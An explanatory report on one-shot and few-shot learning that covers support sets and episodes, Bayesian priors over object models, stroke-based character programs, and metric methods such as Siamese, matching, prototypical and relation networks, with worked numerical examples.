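# One-shot learning: how machine-learning models generalise from a single example, and how reliable the result is

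## What one-shot learning is and why it needs prior knowledge

In one-shot learning, a machine-learning model learns to handle a new class or task from one labelled example. Few-shot learning uses a handful of examples, most often five. Ordinary image classifiers learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures per class, but for many purposes that many aren't available. The survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of drug discovery, where a new molecule has few clinical records because it may be toxic or barely soluble. Examples are also scarce for rare animals, unusual medical conditions, and face-recognition systems that hold one picture of each person.

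Researchers have worked on reusing earlier knowledge for new tasks since the 1980s, according to *Toward Green and Human-Like Artificial Intelligence* (Tsoumplekas, Li and colleagues, 2024). In 2003 and 2006, Fei-Fei Li, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona published a Bayesian method that recognised object categories from one or a few images. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test format that most later work adopted. More recently, large pretrained models have made it possible to put an example in the model's input without changing its weights, which is known as in-context learning.

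Vinyals and colleagues open their paper with a child who learns what a giraffe is from one picture in a book. The child has already seen many other animals and pictures. With machine-learning models, it is similarly unclear how much of the apparent learning from one example happened beforehand, and what that means for anyone relying on the result.

### Five birds, one photograph each

Suppose a program must tell five bird species apart and has one labelled photograph of each. Those five photographs form the support set, the few labelled examples that define the new task. Each new photograph the program must label is a query. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that the support set is so called because it supports decisions about the queries. A test with N candidate classes and K labelled examples of each is called N-way K-shot, so this one is 5-way 1-shot. It is "one-shot"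 even though the program has five labelled photographs in all, because K is the number per class. Random guessing would be right 1/N of the time on average, which is 20% here.

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It divided the species at random into 100 base classes, which the model learns in bulk beforehand, 50 classes for choosing settings, and 50 novel classes, which the model sees only in the support set. At roughly 59 photographs per species, the model studies about 5,900 labelled pictures of other species before it sees the five in the support set.

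An episode is one small task made of a support set and its queries. For each test episode, Chen and colleagues drew five of the novel species and took one photograph of each as support and sixteen more as queries. They averaged the accuracy over 600 episodes. Many methods also train on episodes. *Where, How, and When* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which each training episode imitates the test with classes from the base set. With 100 base species, there are more than 75 million different groups of five to train on.

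A program that has one photograph per class usually labels a query by comparing it with those photographs. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Vinyals and colleagues used 64 numbers for each handwritten character in one of their tests. The program then gives the query the label of the support photograph with the nearest embedding, so the result depends on whether images with nearby embeddings show the same species.

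The original papers use different terms for these things. Chen and colleagues compiled a table of these terms. Their "query set" is called a "batch" in one paper and "test data" in another, and their "base classes" are elsewhere called the "training set". Few-shot learning can also involve tasks other than classification, such as estimating a curve from a few of its points or learning how to act from a few recorded attempts.

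### Zero-shot learning and ordinary transfer

In zero-shot learning, the model gets no labelled example of the new class. It needs some other description of the class, such as a list of attributes or the meaning of its name. CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, can classify a photograph this way by comparing it with the written names of the candidate classes.

*On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP correctly labelled an average of 64.07% of images across several datasets before it was given any examples. After training on one example for each of some classes, the best method reached 79.06% on those classes. The examples probably account for less than the full 15-point gain, because the paper lists the same CLIP figure for classes with and without examples, which suggests that CLIP was scored on all classes together, a harder test. The training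 can also make the model worse at recognising classes it had no examples of, and one method's accuracy on these fell to 44.46%.

Transfer learning is harder to separate from few-shot learning. Ordinarily, a model learns from a source with abundant data and then applies what it learned to a target with less. Tsoumplekas and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of tasks. Transfer involves one source and one target, whereas few-shot learning extracts what many small tasks have in common. The distinction is less clear in practice. Chen and colleagues used plain transfer as their baseline, training a network on the base birds, freezing the part that produces embeddings, and fitting a new classifier to the support set. With a small four-layer network, this scored 47.1% on the 5-way 1-shot bird test. When they changed the classifier to compare directions in the embedding space, it scored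 60.5%, while four methods built on episodes or learned comparison ranged from 50.5% to 62.3%.

"One-shot" seems better used to describe how little data the new task supplies. Transfer is one way of coping with that shortage, and so is meta-learning, which means training over many small tasks so that a model learns a new one quickly. A model trained in either way may still receive ten thousand examples of its new task, in which case nobody would call it one-shot.

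### Why one example cannot settle a rule

Suppose the birds are described by only ten yes/no features, such as red breast, hooked bill and webbed feet. Suppose also that the rule for a species is a conjunction, which is a list of features a bird must have or must lack, such as "red breast and no webbed feet". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules, by the counting method in UW-Madison's lecture slides *Learning Theory Part 1*.

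Now the learner receives one bird of the species, with all ten features visible. For each feature, a rule that fits this bird must either require the value the bird has or ignore the feature, so 2^10 = 1,024 rules remain.

One example has removed more than 98% of the rules, which sounds like a great deal. But take a second bird that differs from the first in a single feature. Of the surviving rules, the 512 that ignore this feature accept the bird and the 512 that insist on it reject the bird. The evidence is exactly balanced. In general, if the new bird differs in d features, 2^(10−d) rules accept it, so a difference of three features leaves 128 in favour and 896 against. The strictest surviving rule insists on all ten features and admits only exact copies of the example; the loosest ignores all ten and admits every bird there is. Both fit the example perfectly. (A negative example, a bird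 that does *not* belong to the species, would tell the learner far less. It rules out only the 1,024 rules that would have accepted it and leaves 58,025.)

By contrast, a learner that already knows which two features matter, say the breast and the bill, starts with 3^2 = 9 rules, and the same single bird leaves it with 4. All four accept any new bird that matches on breast and bill, whatever its other eight features are like. The learner is unsure only about birds that differ on one or both. If it also knows that the rule uses both features, the one example leaves a single rule.

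Without such knowledge, the usual remedy is more data. The UW-Madison slides show that, in the ten-feature case, 312 examples are enough for a learner that returns any rule fitting all its examples to have an error of at most 5% with 99% probability. This is an upper bound, and such bounds are generally loose, so fewer examples may be enough, though one will not be.

Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in statistical terms. The goal is to minimise expected risk, the average loss over all the inputs a model will receive. But a learner can calculate only its empirical risk, the average loss over the examples it has. The two are close when there are many examples. With a single photograph, the empirical risk is the loss on that photograph, and in the bird case 1,024 rules share the lowest possible loss of zero.

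They also split a learner's total error into two parts. Estimation error comes from choosing a rule based on the examples at hand. Approximation error is the gap between the best rule the learner can consider and the best possible rule. Narrowing the choice to two features greatly reduces estimation error, but it can increase approximation error if the new task doesn't resemble the old ones. For example, if a species differs from its neighbours only in its feet, a learner restricted to breast and bill will never learn to tell them apart, however many examples it sees.

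When several rules fit the examples equally well, a learner needs some other basis for choosing between them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this basis bias in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins repeat his definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. The term is not a criticism here. A learner without bias could memorise the bird it was shown but would have no grounds for classifying the next one.

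### Where the missing information comes from

If the example cannot supply the information, something else must. There are four main sources, and practical systems often mix them.

- A prior over models is a probability distribution, estimated from earlier categories, that makes some of the rules fitting the example far more likely than others.
- A learned space is an embedding trained on base classes, in which distance already follows the kinds of difference that separate one class from another.
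- A learned adaptation procedure is a starting point or an updating method, tuned over many small tasks, that lets a model reach a good solution in a few steps from one example.
- Broad pretraining, on large collections of images or text gathered before the new task is known, can leave a model so well prepared that the example mainly indicates which task to perform.

In a 5-way test by Vinyals and colleagues, earlier training raised accuracy much more than four extra examples per class did. The test used miniImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs in 100 classes. With one example per class, comparing raw pixels gave 23.0% accuracy, barely above chance. The same kind of comparison in a learned embedding gave 41.2%, and the best variant, which also adjusted its weights on the support set, reached 46.6%. Comparing raw pixels with five examples per class gave only 26.6%.

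Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured the effect of prior knowledge more broadly in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*. They trained three standard few-shot architectures on eight image datasets, both with pretraining and from the support set alone. Pretraining on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over tasks with one to ten examples per class, while pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. They object to the usual benchmarks because a model trained on a hundred other birds from the same collection has had abundant data of almost exactly the right kind, even if it has never seen the new species. Someone with a truly scarce type of image will rarely have such data. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the running case in this report.

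### What can go wrong

Robustness is how well performance holds up when the examples, inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or deliberately. Average accuracy over hundreds of random episodes is a poor measure of it, because a user has to rely on a single support set. There are four separate threats to robustness, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The example may be unrepresentative. The only photograph of a species might show a juvenile, or a bird half hidden by leaves. Learning theory allows for this kind of bad luck. Its standard form of guarantee is that a learner is "probably approximately correct", and Kanade's *Computational Learning Theory* explains that "probably" covers samples that misrepresent the data. Kanade calls this a low-probability event, which is reasonable when the learner has many examples. When it has only one, there are no others to offset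 a misleading example.

Someone may also have altered the example on purpose. Tampering with the support photograph is more serious than tampering with a query, which spoils only one answer, because the photograph is the system's entire definition of the class and affects every later query. The change may be too slight for a person to notice, so checking that the picture shows the right bird doesn't protect against it.

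An unfamiliar domain causes trouble even when the example is typical and accurate. A network trained on photographs may have learned to rely on colours and textures that mean nothing in an X-ray or a page of musical notation. The assumption that the new domain resembles the old one then fails. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured a gap of almost ten points between pretraining on a familiar domain and pretraining on a foreign one, which gives an idea of the average loss. Better photographs of the new classes do not supply the missing knowledge, although further training on several of them can recover part of the loss.

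The input may also belong to no known class. In the standard test, every query shows one of the N candidates, so a model never has to reject an input. Vinyals and colleagues' method turns its similarity scores into weights that always add up to one, and divides them among the labels in the support set. If that set contains five bird species, the system will give a sixth species, or a squirrel, one of those five names. To avoid this, it needs a way to reject inputs, which researchers call open-set recognition. But one example per class gives it very little information about how far from that example a genuine member may lie.

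## Learning a prior from earlier categories

The first explicit solution to the one-shot problem was a method for deciding whether a picture contains a new kind of object or only background. The fullest account is by Li, Fergus and Perona, in *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2006). They reasoned that once a system had learned a few categories from plenty of pictures, it could draw general knowledge from them, in the form of a prior over possible models of an object, and use it to learn the next category from fewer pictures.

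### An object as a constellation of parts

Li and colleagues used the constellation model, which Perona, Fergus and others had developed earlier for large training sets. The model describes a category by a few parts, what each part looks like and how the parts are arranged, without anyone specifying the parts in advance.

A detector first finds about 20 regions that stand out in a grey-scale picture. The program shrinks each region to 11 by 11 pixels and summarises it in ten numbers. It then considers which regions could correspond to the model's four parts. Because the parts must run from left to right, 20 regions allow 4,845 possible assignments, and the program adds up the probabilities of all of them instead of choosing one.

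Each part's appearance is described by a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average and a spread for each of the ten numbers, so four parts need 80 parameters. Shape is described by one joint distribution over the positions of three parts relative to the leftmost, which needs another 27. Faces have a narrow shape distribution because the eyes and nose are in similar positions from one face to the next. The positions of a zebra's parts vary more, but its stripes make the appearance distribution narrow.

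That makes 107 parameters. One photograph supplies only 46 numbers once the program has matched regions to parts, and a single value gives no information about spread.

### From three old categories to a new one

In the main experiments, the prior came from spotted cats, faces and airplanes. Li and colleagues fitted ten ordinary models to each category, using far more pictures than they would use for the new category. Each of the 30 models is a list of 107 numbers, or a point in a space with 107 dimensions. Li and colleagues then fitted a probability distribution to the 30 points. Models trained on random background pictures were in a different part of this space, so the prior gives higher probability to models of coherent objects than to models of clutter.

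Next, the program updates the prior with the support images. The first version of the method, *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2003), includes the rule for a part's average position or appearance, which is a weighted mean:

new average = (N × average in the support images + β × prior average) / (N + β)

Here N is the number of support images and β is the weight of the prior, measured in images. If β were 4, a single photograph would supply one fifth of the estimate, and five photographs would supply five ninths. Similar rules update the spreads. The parts aren't labelled in the images, so the program alternates between estimating which regions are the parts and updating the distribution until the changes become very small. The result, called the posterior, is still a distribution over models.

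### Why averaging beats the best single model

To judge a query, the program computes a ratio:

R = ∫ p(query | θ) p(θ | support set) dθ ÷ p(query | background)

The symbol θ stands for the 107 parameters. The first term is the probability of the query's features under one particular model, and the second is how plausible that model is given the support images. The integral averages the first term over all possible models, weighting each by its plausibility. The denominator is the probability of the same features under a fixed model of background clutter. If R exceeds a threshold, the program reports that the object is present.

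Two simpler methods replace the integral with a single θ. Maximum likelihood picks the model that fits the support images best and ignores the prior. Maximum a posteriori picks the most probable model once the prior is included. Either is reasonable if the posterior has a sharp peak, as it usually does with plenty of data, but with one image many models remain plausible.

Suppose two models of a bird agree on the average position of the beak tip, and the support photograph shows it exactly there. The position has a standard deviation of 2 pixels in one model and 10 in the other. If both were equally likely beforehand, the photograph makes the narrow model five times as likely as the wide one, so a method that keeps only the best model keeps the narrow one. If a query photograph then shows the tip 10 pixels away, the narrow model gives that position a probability density of about 0.0000007,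 and the bird looks like background clutter. The wide model gives it 0.024. Averaging the two, with weights of five sixths for the narrow model and one sixth for the wide one, gives 0.004, more than 5,000 times the narrow model's figure, because the average still allows for variation that one photograph cannot show.

### The test on 101 categories

Two helpers chose 97 categories by leafing through a dictionary for entries with drawings, then collected pictures of them from Google. Adding the four categories from earlier work made 101. In each test, the program had to separate 50 pictures of the object from 50 background pictures. Li and colleagues repeated each test ten times with different training images.

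With one training image, neither maximum likelihood nor maximum a posteriori converged on a model. With a few images, the averaging method consistently did better than both. Maximum a posteriori used the same prior and still did worse, so the averaging itself helped. By 15 images, maximum likelihood had caught up on average. Li and colleagues had expected this to take around 100 images, and they attributed the early tie to a prior that was too simple.

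They summarise detection from one to five images as roughly 70–95% correct, where guessing gives 50%. For faces, a single image raised accuracy from 50%, with the prior alone, to 82%. The summary range leaves out the worst categories. With one image, accuracy was 65% for crocodiles and 58% for mayflies, not far above guessing. When the program had to choose among all 101 categories, it was right 10.4% of the time with three images per category and 17.7% with fifteen. Both results beat chance, which is about 1%, but the system was too inaccurate to use, and its authors called it "just a toy".

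### Characters as small programs

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) uses a much more detailed prior for a much narrower subject, handwritten characters. Its method, Bayesian Program Learning, represents a character as a small program that draws it in strokes, each made of simple pen movements separated by brief pauses. Relations between strokes determine where each one starts, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or somewhere along it.

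To make up a character, the system chooses the number of strokes and the number of movements in each. It then picks the movements from a library, with each choice depending on the one before, and adds the relations. This gives a plan. Carrying out the plan adds small wobbles to the pen's path, stretches or tilts the whole character, and turns the path into ink. The probability of a plan together with one drawing and its image is a product:

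P(plan) × P(drawing | plan) × P(image | drawing)

The system estimates these probabilities from 30 alphabets, for which Lake and colleagues had recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images.

Given one image of a new character, the system quickly searches for sets of strokes that could have produced it, then refines the most promising ones. Each set is a program for drawing the character. To classify a query image, the system refits these programs to it, allowing for the usual variation in handwriting, and scores how probable the query is given the example. To draw a new version of the character, it runs a program again with new random variation. On a test with 20 candidates, it made slightly fewer errors than people did.

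Lake and colleagues credit three ingredients for their system's performance. Compositionality means building characters from reusable parts. Causality means that the program follows how a person draws the character. Learning to learn means taking the probabilities from earlier alphabets. They tested compositionality by limiting one version of the system to a single stroke per character. They tested learning to learn by disrupting what another version had learned about how drawings of the same character vary.

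| Version | Classification errors | Judges correctly picking out the machine's drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.3% | 52% |
| Without learning to learn | 11.0% | 80% |
| Without compositionality | 14.0% | 65% |

Judges who guessed would have been right half the time, so the full system's drawings nearly passed for human ones.

The evidence for causality is less direct. Judges who watched films of characters being drawn could tell the machine's drawings from people's 59% of the time, and 71% of the time when the learned order and direction of strokes were randomised. For classification, Lake and colleagues cite the system's lead over neural networks, but those networks differ from it in many other ways.

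### The dispute over built-in structure

The system learned its probabilities from data, but people wrote the part about strokes and pens. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued more generally for machines that build causal models and start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that prior knowledge is essential but wanted machines to learn most of it. A designer can copy a model of physics from a mature science, but they asked who could write an equally detailed model of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

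Lake and colleagues had objected that a competing neural network needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the stroke model also depends on pretraining, because its designer drew on a lifetime of experience when deciding to describe characters by strokes. The neural network could also produce new characters from one example, and the same design worked on faces without change.

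The best evidence for building in strong assumptions comes from *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019). When the number of background alphabets was cut from 30 to five, the stroke model's error rate rose only from 3.3% to about 4.2%, while that of a network trained to compare embeddings rose from 13.7% to about 30%. Lake and colleagues call their strong assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" when background data are this limited. However, the stroke model learned from recorded pen movements and the network only from finished images, so some of the difference may come from the richer data.

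Botvinick and colleagues seem right that the stroke model started with more than five alphabets. But the 2019 result still matters to anyone with little background data and a subject that people understand well, because building in the subject's structure can greatly reduce the training needed. This approach helps much less with the five bird species, since nobody knows how to write a short program that generates a finch. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a richer programming language can express more concepts but also leaves the system with far more programs to search.

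### When the prior is wrong

An unsuitable prior can also make the weighted mean above inaccurate. Suppose a prior learned from songbirds places the head 2 units from the body, and the single photograph of a new species, a heron, shows it at 7. If the prior is worth four images, the estimate is 3, which is wrong for this heron and for most others. Twenty photographs averaging 7 would bring it to about 6.2. With only one, the error stays large, and the user has no second labelled heron to check the estimate against.

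Li and colleagues tried this on artificial data, teaching their program a triangle with three priors. When the prior came from triangles, maximum likelihood needed more than 100 examples to perform as well as the program. Priors from squares or trapeziums helped much less, and maximum likelihood matched them with fewer than 30 examples.

More examples cannot correct a mistake in a model's structure. The constellation model, as Li and colleagues used it, allows only one viewpoint per category, so it doesn't fit pictures of an animal from several sides. They also thought it ill-suited to jointed bodies and to objects such as bottles, whose outline matters more than their surface. The stroke model does not explicitly represent symmetry or optional strokes, such as the bar that some people put through a 7. If taught a plain 7, it would probably score a crossed 7 too low.

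### Priors learned by neural networks

Researchers have recently tried to get the benefits of a prior with less design by hand. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) stay closest to the original idea in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*. They learn a distribution over a neural network's weights from a collection of datasets, much as Li and colleagues learned one over 107 parameters from 30 fitted models.

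Other methods combine what a designer specifies with what is learned from data. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) starts from a Bayesian model of a game in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. The model has 5,084 hand-specified hypotheses, such as "even numbers". One version of the method keeps all of them and uses people's answers to learn only their prior probabilities. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a network only on artificial sequences with generic dynamics. The designed prior therefore contains no language, and the network must infer whatever it can about a language from the text in its input.

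Training on many small tasks may give a network a prior in the Bayesian sense, though this is less clear. In work that first appeared in 2023, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on thousands of artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule, with simple rules more common than complicated ones. Afterwards, the network learned new languages from a few strings about as well as a Bayesian program did. They concluded that it had learned the preference for simple rules.

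Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, changed the mix of training languages to test whether networks learn a preference for simplicity. Networks trained mostly on complicated rules did as well as those trained mostly on simple ones. Training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. The benefit disappeared when Goodale and colleagues switched to a type of network that is poor at counting. They concluded that training had given the networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity.

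*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that McCoy and Griffiths's method only chooses good starting weights. A Bayesian prior affects every update, whereas a network can move away from its starting weights as it trains. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued training, the network fitted its examples better but new strings worse.

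They also tested the rule "some number of a's, then the same number of b's". After 1,000 examples with at most 16 a's, the network placed the end of the string correctly for up to 38 a's, though a learner that had found the rule would be right at any length. After ten examples with at most four a's, it was correct for up to 51. Ten short strings could hardly have taught it to count that far, so it probably already had most of a counting mechanism, as Goodale and colleagues suggest, and mainly learned from the examples when to use it.

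## Comparing new examples in a learned space

In the constellation and stroke models, a person decides what an object is made of, whereas metric learning leaves that decision to a neural network. Training produces an embedding that places inputs of the same class close together and inputs of different classes far apart, so the nearest support example is likely to have the right label. In most versions, the network's weights stay fixed when new classes arrive. The program only computes and stores an embedding for each of the five bird photographs, so anything it has learned about which differences between birds matter came from other birds.

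### Same or different

A Siamese network is a pair of identical networks with the same weights, each of which receives one of two images. *Learning from Few Examples* (2022) traces the design to signature verification. Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov applied it to one-shot image recognition in 2015. Two images go in, and the probability that they show the same class comes out:

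p(same) = σ( Σⱼ αⱼ |f(x₁)ⱼ − f(x₂)ⱼ| )

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, j runs over the numbers in it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights αⱼ, which the network learns along with the embedding, set how much each difference counts. Koch and colleagues also tried straight-line distance, but the absolute differences worked better, according to *Siamese Networks for Large-Scale Author Identification* (2019). As written, the formula gives two identical images a probability of only 0.5, because every difference is zero. The layer that computes the sum usually adds a learned constant, which corrects this.

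The training loss is −log p for a pair from the same class and −log(1 − p) for a pair from different classes, where p is the network's estimated probability that the classes match. For photographs of two different species, the loss is 2.3 if p is 0.9 and about 0.1 if p is 0.1. The 100 base species, with roughly 59 photographs each, yield some 171,000 same-species pairs and 17 million different-species pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, but they still provide many comparisons for training.

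To label a new bird, the program compares it with each of the five support photographs and takes the label of the highest-scoring one. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* notes that Siamese training does not directly optimise performance on such tasks. During training, the network judges one pair at a time and never chooses among several candidates. Vinyals and colleagues found that their own Siamese network was almost as accurate as their method on handwritten characters with five examples per class, but the gap was larger with one.

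### A weighted vote

The method of Vinyals and colleagues, matching networks, takes in the query and the whole support set together. Each support example votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the closer it is to the query:

P(class k) = Σ a(q, xᵢ), summed over the support examples of class k

a(q, xᵢ) = exp(cos(f(q), f(xᵢ))) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(f(q), f(xⱼ)))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second line is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is a probability for every class in the support set. The loss is −log P(true class), averaged over the queries.

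Since a cosine always lies between -1 and 1, the formula can't give any class more than about 65% when there are five classes with one example each. It reaches that figure only if the query matches one support photograph exactly and points directly away from the other four. Later methods first multiply the cosine by an adjustable number. *Meta-Baseline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts this number at 10 and adjusts it during training, which removes the ceiling almost entirely. A figure such as "65% finch" therefore depends on an arbitrary scale as well as on how much the birds look alike.

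Vinyals and colleagues also saw a weakness in embedding each photograph separately. If two of the five species look nearly the same, it would help to embed them so that their differences stand out. Their extension, full context embeddings, uses a recurrent network, which processes items in sequence, to make each embedding in the support set depend on all the others. This added about two percentage points of accuracy on miniImageNet and made no difference on handwritten characters.

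### Distance to a prototype

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the vote. Their method averages the support embeddings of each class into a prototype, cₖ, and compares the query only with the prototypes:

P(class k) = exp(−‖f(q) − cₖ‖²) ÷ Σₘ exp(−‖f(q) − cₘ‖²)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and m runs over all candidate classes. The inputs, output and loss are the same as for matching networks.

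Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The support photograph of species A lies at (0, 0), that of species B at (4, 0), and the query at (1, 1). The squared distance from the query to A is 1² + 1² = 2, and to B it is 3² + 1² = 10. So

P(A) = e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + e⁻¹⁰) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.9997

If the network had produced the same layout at half the size, the squared distances would be 0.5 and 2.5, and P(A) would fall to about 0.88, although the query would still be in the same place relative to the two species.

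With one example per class, each prototype is just the embedding of that example, and a matching network also compares the query with one embedding per class. As Snell and colleagues point out, the two methods are then the same except for the distance they use. The choice of distance can still change the prediction. For example, if class A's embedding is at (1, 0), class B's is at (4, 4) and the query's is at (1, 1), the query is far closer to A by squared distance, at 1 against 18. By cosine similarity it matches B perfectly, because both lie in the same direction from the origin, and the matching network chooses B with a probability of 57%.

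With two examples per class, the methods can disagree even when they use the same distance. Suppose class A has examples at (0, 0) and (0, 6), class B has examples at (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the query is again at (1, 1). A vote based on squared distance gives A 91%, because one of A's examples is close to the query. The prototypical network averages each class's examples first. This puts A's prototype at (0, 3), three units from either of its examples, and B's at (3, 1), so the network gives B 73%. Averaging works well for classes that form one compact cluster and badly for a class with two distinct forms, such as a species whose males and females look different.

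Snell and colleagues found that squared distance gave considerably better results than cosine for both methods. They suspected that this was because a prototypical network represents each class by the average of its examples, and the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the change also helped with one example per class, when there is nothing to average. Another factor may have been that unscaled cosines limit the probability a model can give the correct class, which keeps the loss high even when the model is right. With 20 classes in a training episode, the limit is 28%.

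### Learning the comparison itself

All three methods learn an embedding and then apply a comparison whose general form is fixed in advance. In *Learning to Compare*, Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017) instead train a second network to do the comparing. In their relation network, the embedding of each image is a stack of small grids, which keeps some information about where things are in the picture. The program joins the query's stack to that of a support example and feeds the result to the second network, which produces a relation score r between 0 and 1. If a class has several examples, the program first adds their embeddings together. The loss is the sum of (r − t)² over all pairs, where t is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. The query takes the label of the class with the highest score.

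Sung and colleagues argue that a fixed distance compares two embeddings number by number, so it fails whenever the embedding hasn't already separated the classes. They built an artificial example with two-number embeddings in which the points that match a given query form a complicated pattern instead of a cluster around it. The relation network could separate matches from non-matches, but a learned rule for stretching and rotating the space could not, even with extra embedding layers.

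The drawback of this flexibility is that nothing in the design guarantees that comparing x with y gives the same score as comparing y with x, or that an image counts as similar to itself, although Sung and colleagues found that their trained networks behaved properly in both respects. Real images may seldom need such a flexible comparison. On miniImageNet with one example per class, the relation network scored about one point higher than the prototypical network, a difference within the margin of error. This fits Snell and colleagues' view that a good enough embedding can capture all the complexity, so that a simple distance is enough for the comparison.

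### Why train on episodes?

All of these methods except the Siamese network originally learned from episodes. At each step, the program draws an episode from the base classes, labels its queries by comparing them with the support set, calculates the loss from the true labels and adjusts the embedding to reduce it. The next step uses different classes. Vinyals and colleagues based this training on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". An ordinary classifier learns to sort images into a fixed list of classes, not to handle new ones, so it seemed natural to train a one-shot learner on the one-shot task.

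Snell and colleagues got better results when each training episode had more classes than the test, rather than the same number. They used 30-way episodes to prepare for 5-way tests on miniImageNet. They thought the harder task forced the network to make finer distinctions.

Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, questioned whether matching and prototypical networks needed episodes. An episode compares queries only with supports, not with each other. A training episode built like the bird test, with one support photograph and sixteen queries for each of five species, contains 85 photographs. These form 3,570 pairs, but only the 400 query-support pairs affect the loss.

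Laenen and Bertinetto removed the division into supports and queries. They predicted each image's label from all the other images in the batch, weighted by the same softmax over squared distances. This older method is called neighbourhood component analysis. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, embeddings trained this way did better than those from every episodic set-up they tried, at all three batch sizes. They concluded that for these two methods, training on episodes is much like throwing away part of each batch at random. They deliberately left out methods that change a model's weights within each episode, so their result doesn't extend to those.

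Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on all the base classes at once, removed its last layer and labelled queries by the nearest class average. This procedure beat many methods trained on episodes. Further training on episodes raised its one-shot accuracy by about four points on miniImageNet, but by only half a point on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark that takes its base and novel classes from different broad categories. During this further training, performance on new pictures of the base classes could keep improving while performance on novel classes got worse.

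Each training episode gives the network practice at five-way choices like those in the test, but only among base classes, and the network can get better at these by specialising in them. Training on episodes seems to help most when the base classes resemble the novel ones, which a user with an unusual kind of image can't assume.

### The same rule on pretrained features

If ordinary training produces a good embedding, a simple method may be enough for one-shot classification. *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) used nearest-neighbour comparison on features from an ordinary classifier, after centring and normalising them. Centring subtracts the average embedding of the base classes from every embedding, and normalising then divides each embedding by its length. For a small four-layer network on miniImageNet, the two adjustments together raised one-shot accuracy from 33% to 50%,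 matching a prototypical network.

Centring moves every embedding by the same amount, so it leaves the distances between them unchanged but changes their directions. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. If the base average is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Normalising then scales each embedding to length one, leaving only its direction. This also means that the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity makes little difference, because the squared distance between two embeddings of length one is 2 − 2cos, so both measures pick the same nearest example.

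The adjustments barely improved a network trained with the prototypical loss. This suggests that an embedding adapts to the distance used in training, and that the adjustments matter mainly when measuring distances between features trained for another purpose.

Researchers now often do this with much larger networks. In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) froze a vision transformer (a type of image network) pretrained on ImageNet and assigned each new image to the class with the nearest average. With five examples per class, this was more accurate on average than two trained additions across birds, satellite images and skin lesions. With one example per class, using the new image to adjust the class averages raised accuracy by about two points on satellite images and 0.2 on birds, but lowered it by 0.2 on skin lesions.

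The plain class average reached 93% on birds with one photograph per species, compared with around 50 to 60% for the small networks trained only on other birds. Nearly all of the improvement must come from the pretrained network, since both methods use the same final rule. Karania and Maul caution that classes they held out as new may have appeared in the pretraining data, in which case "one-shot" describes only the labels the user supplied, not the network's earlier training.

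### Adding a vote to a text-based classifier

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, add a vote from labelled photographs to CLIP's scores for the written class names, without any further training. The program passes each support photograph through CLIP's image network and stores the embedding together with its label. For a query q, the score of class k is

score(k) = α × Σ exp(−β(1 − cos(q, xᵢ))) + cos(q, tₖ)

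The sum runs over the stored photographs xᵢ of class k, and tₖ is CLIP's embedding of the class name. The first term is essentially a matching network's vote, and the second is CLIP's original score. A larger β makes a photograph's vote shrink faster as its similarity to the new image drops. α sets the weight of the photographs relative to the text, and Zhang and colleagues set it high when the new images are very different from CLIP's training data.

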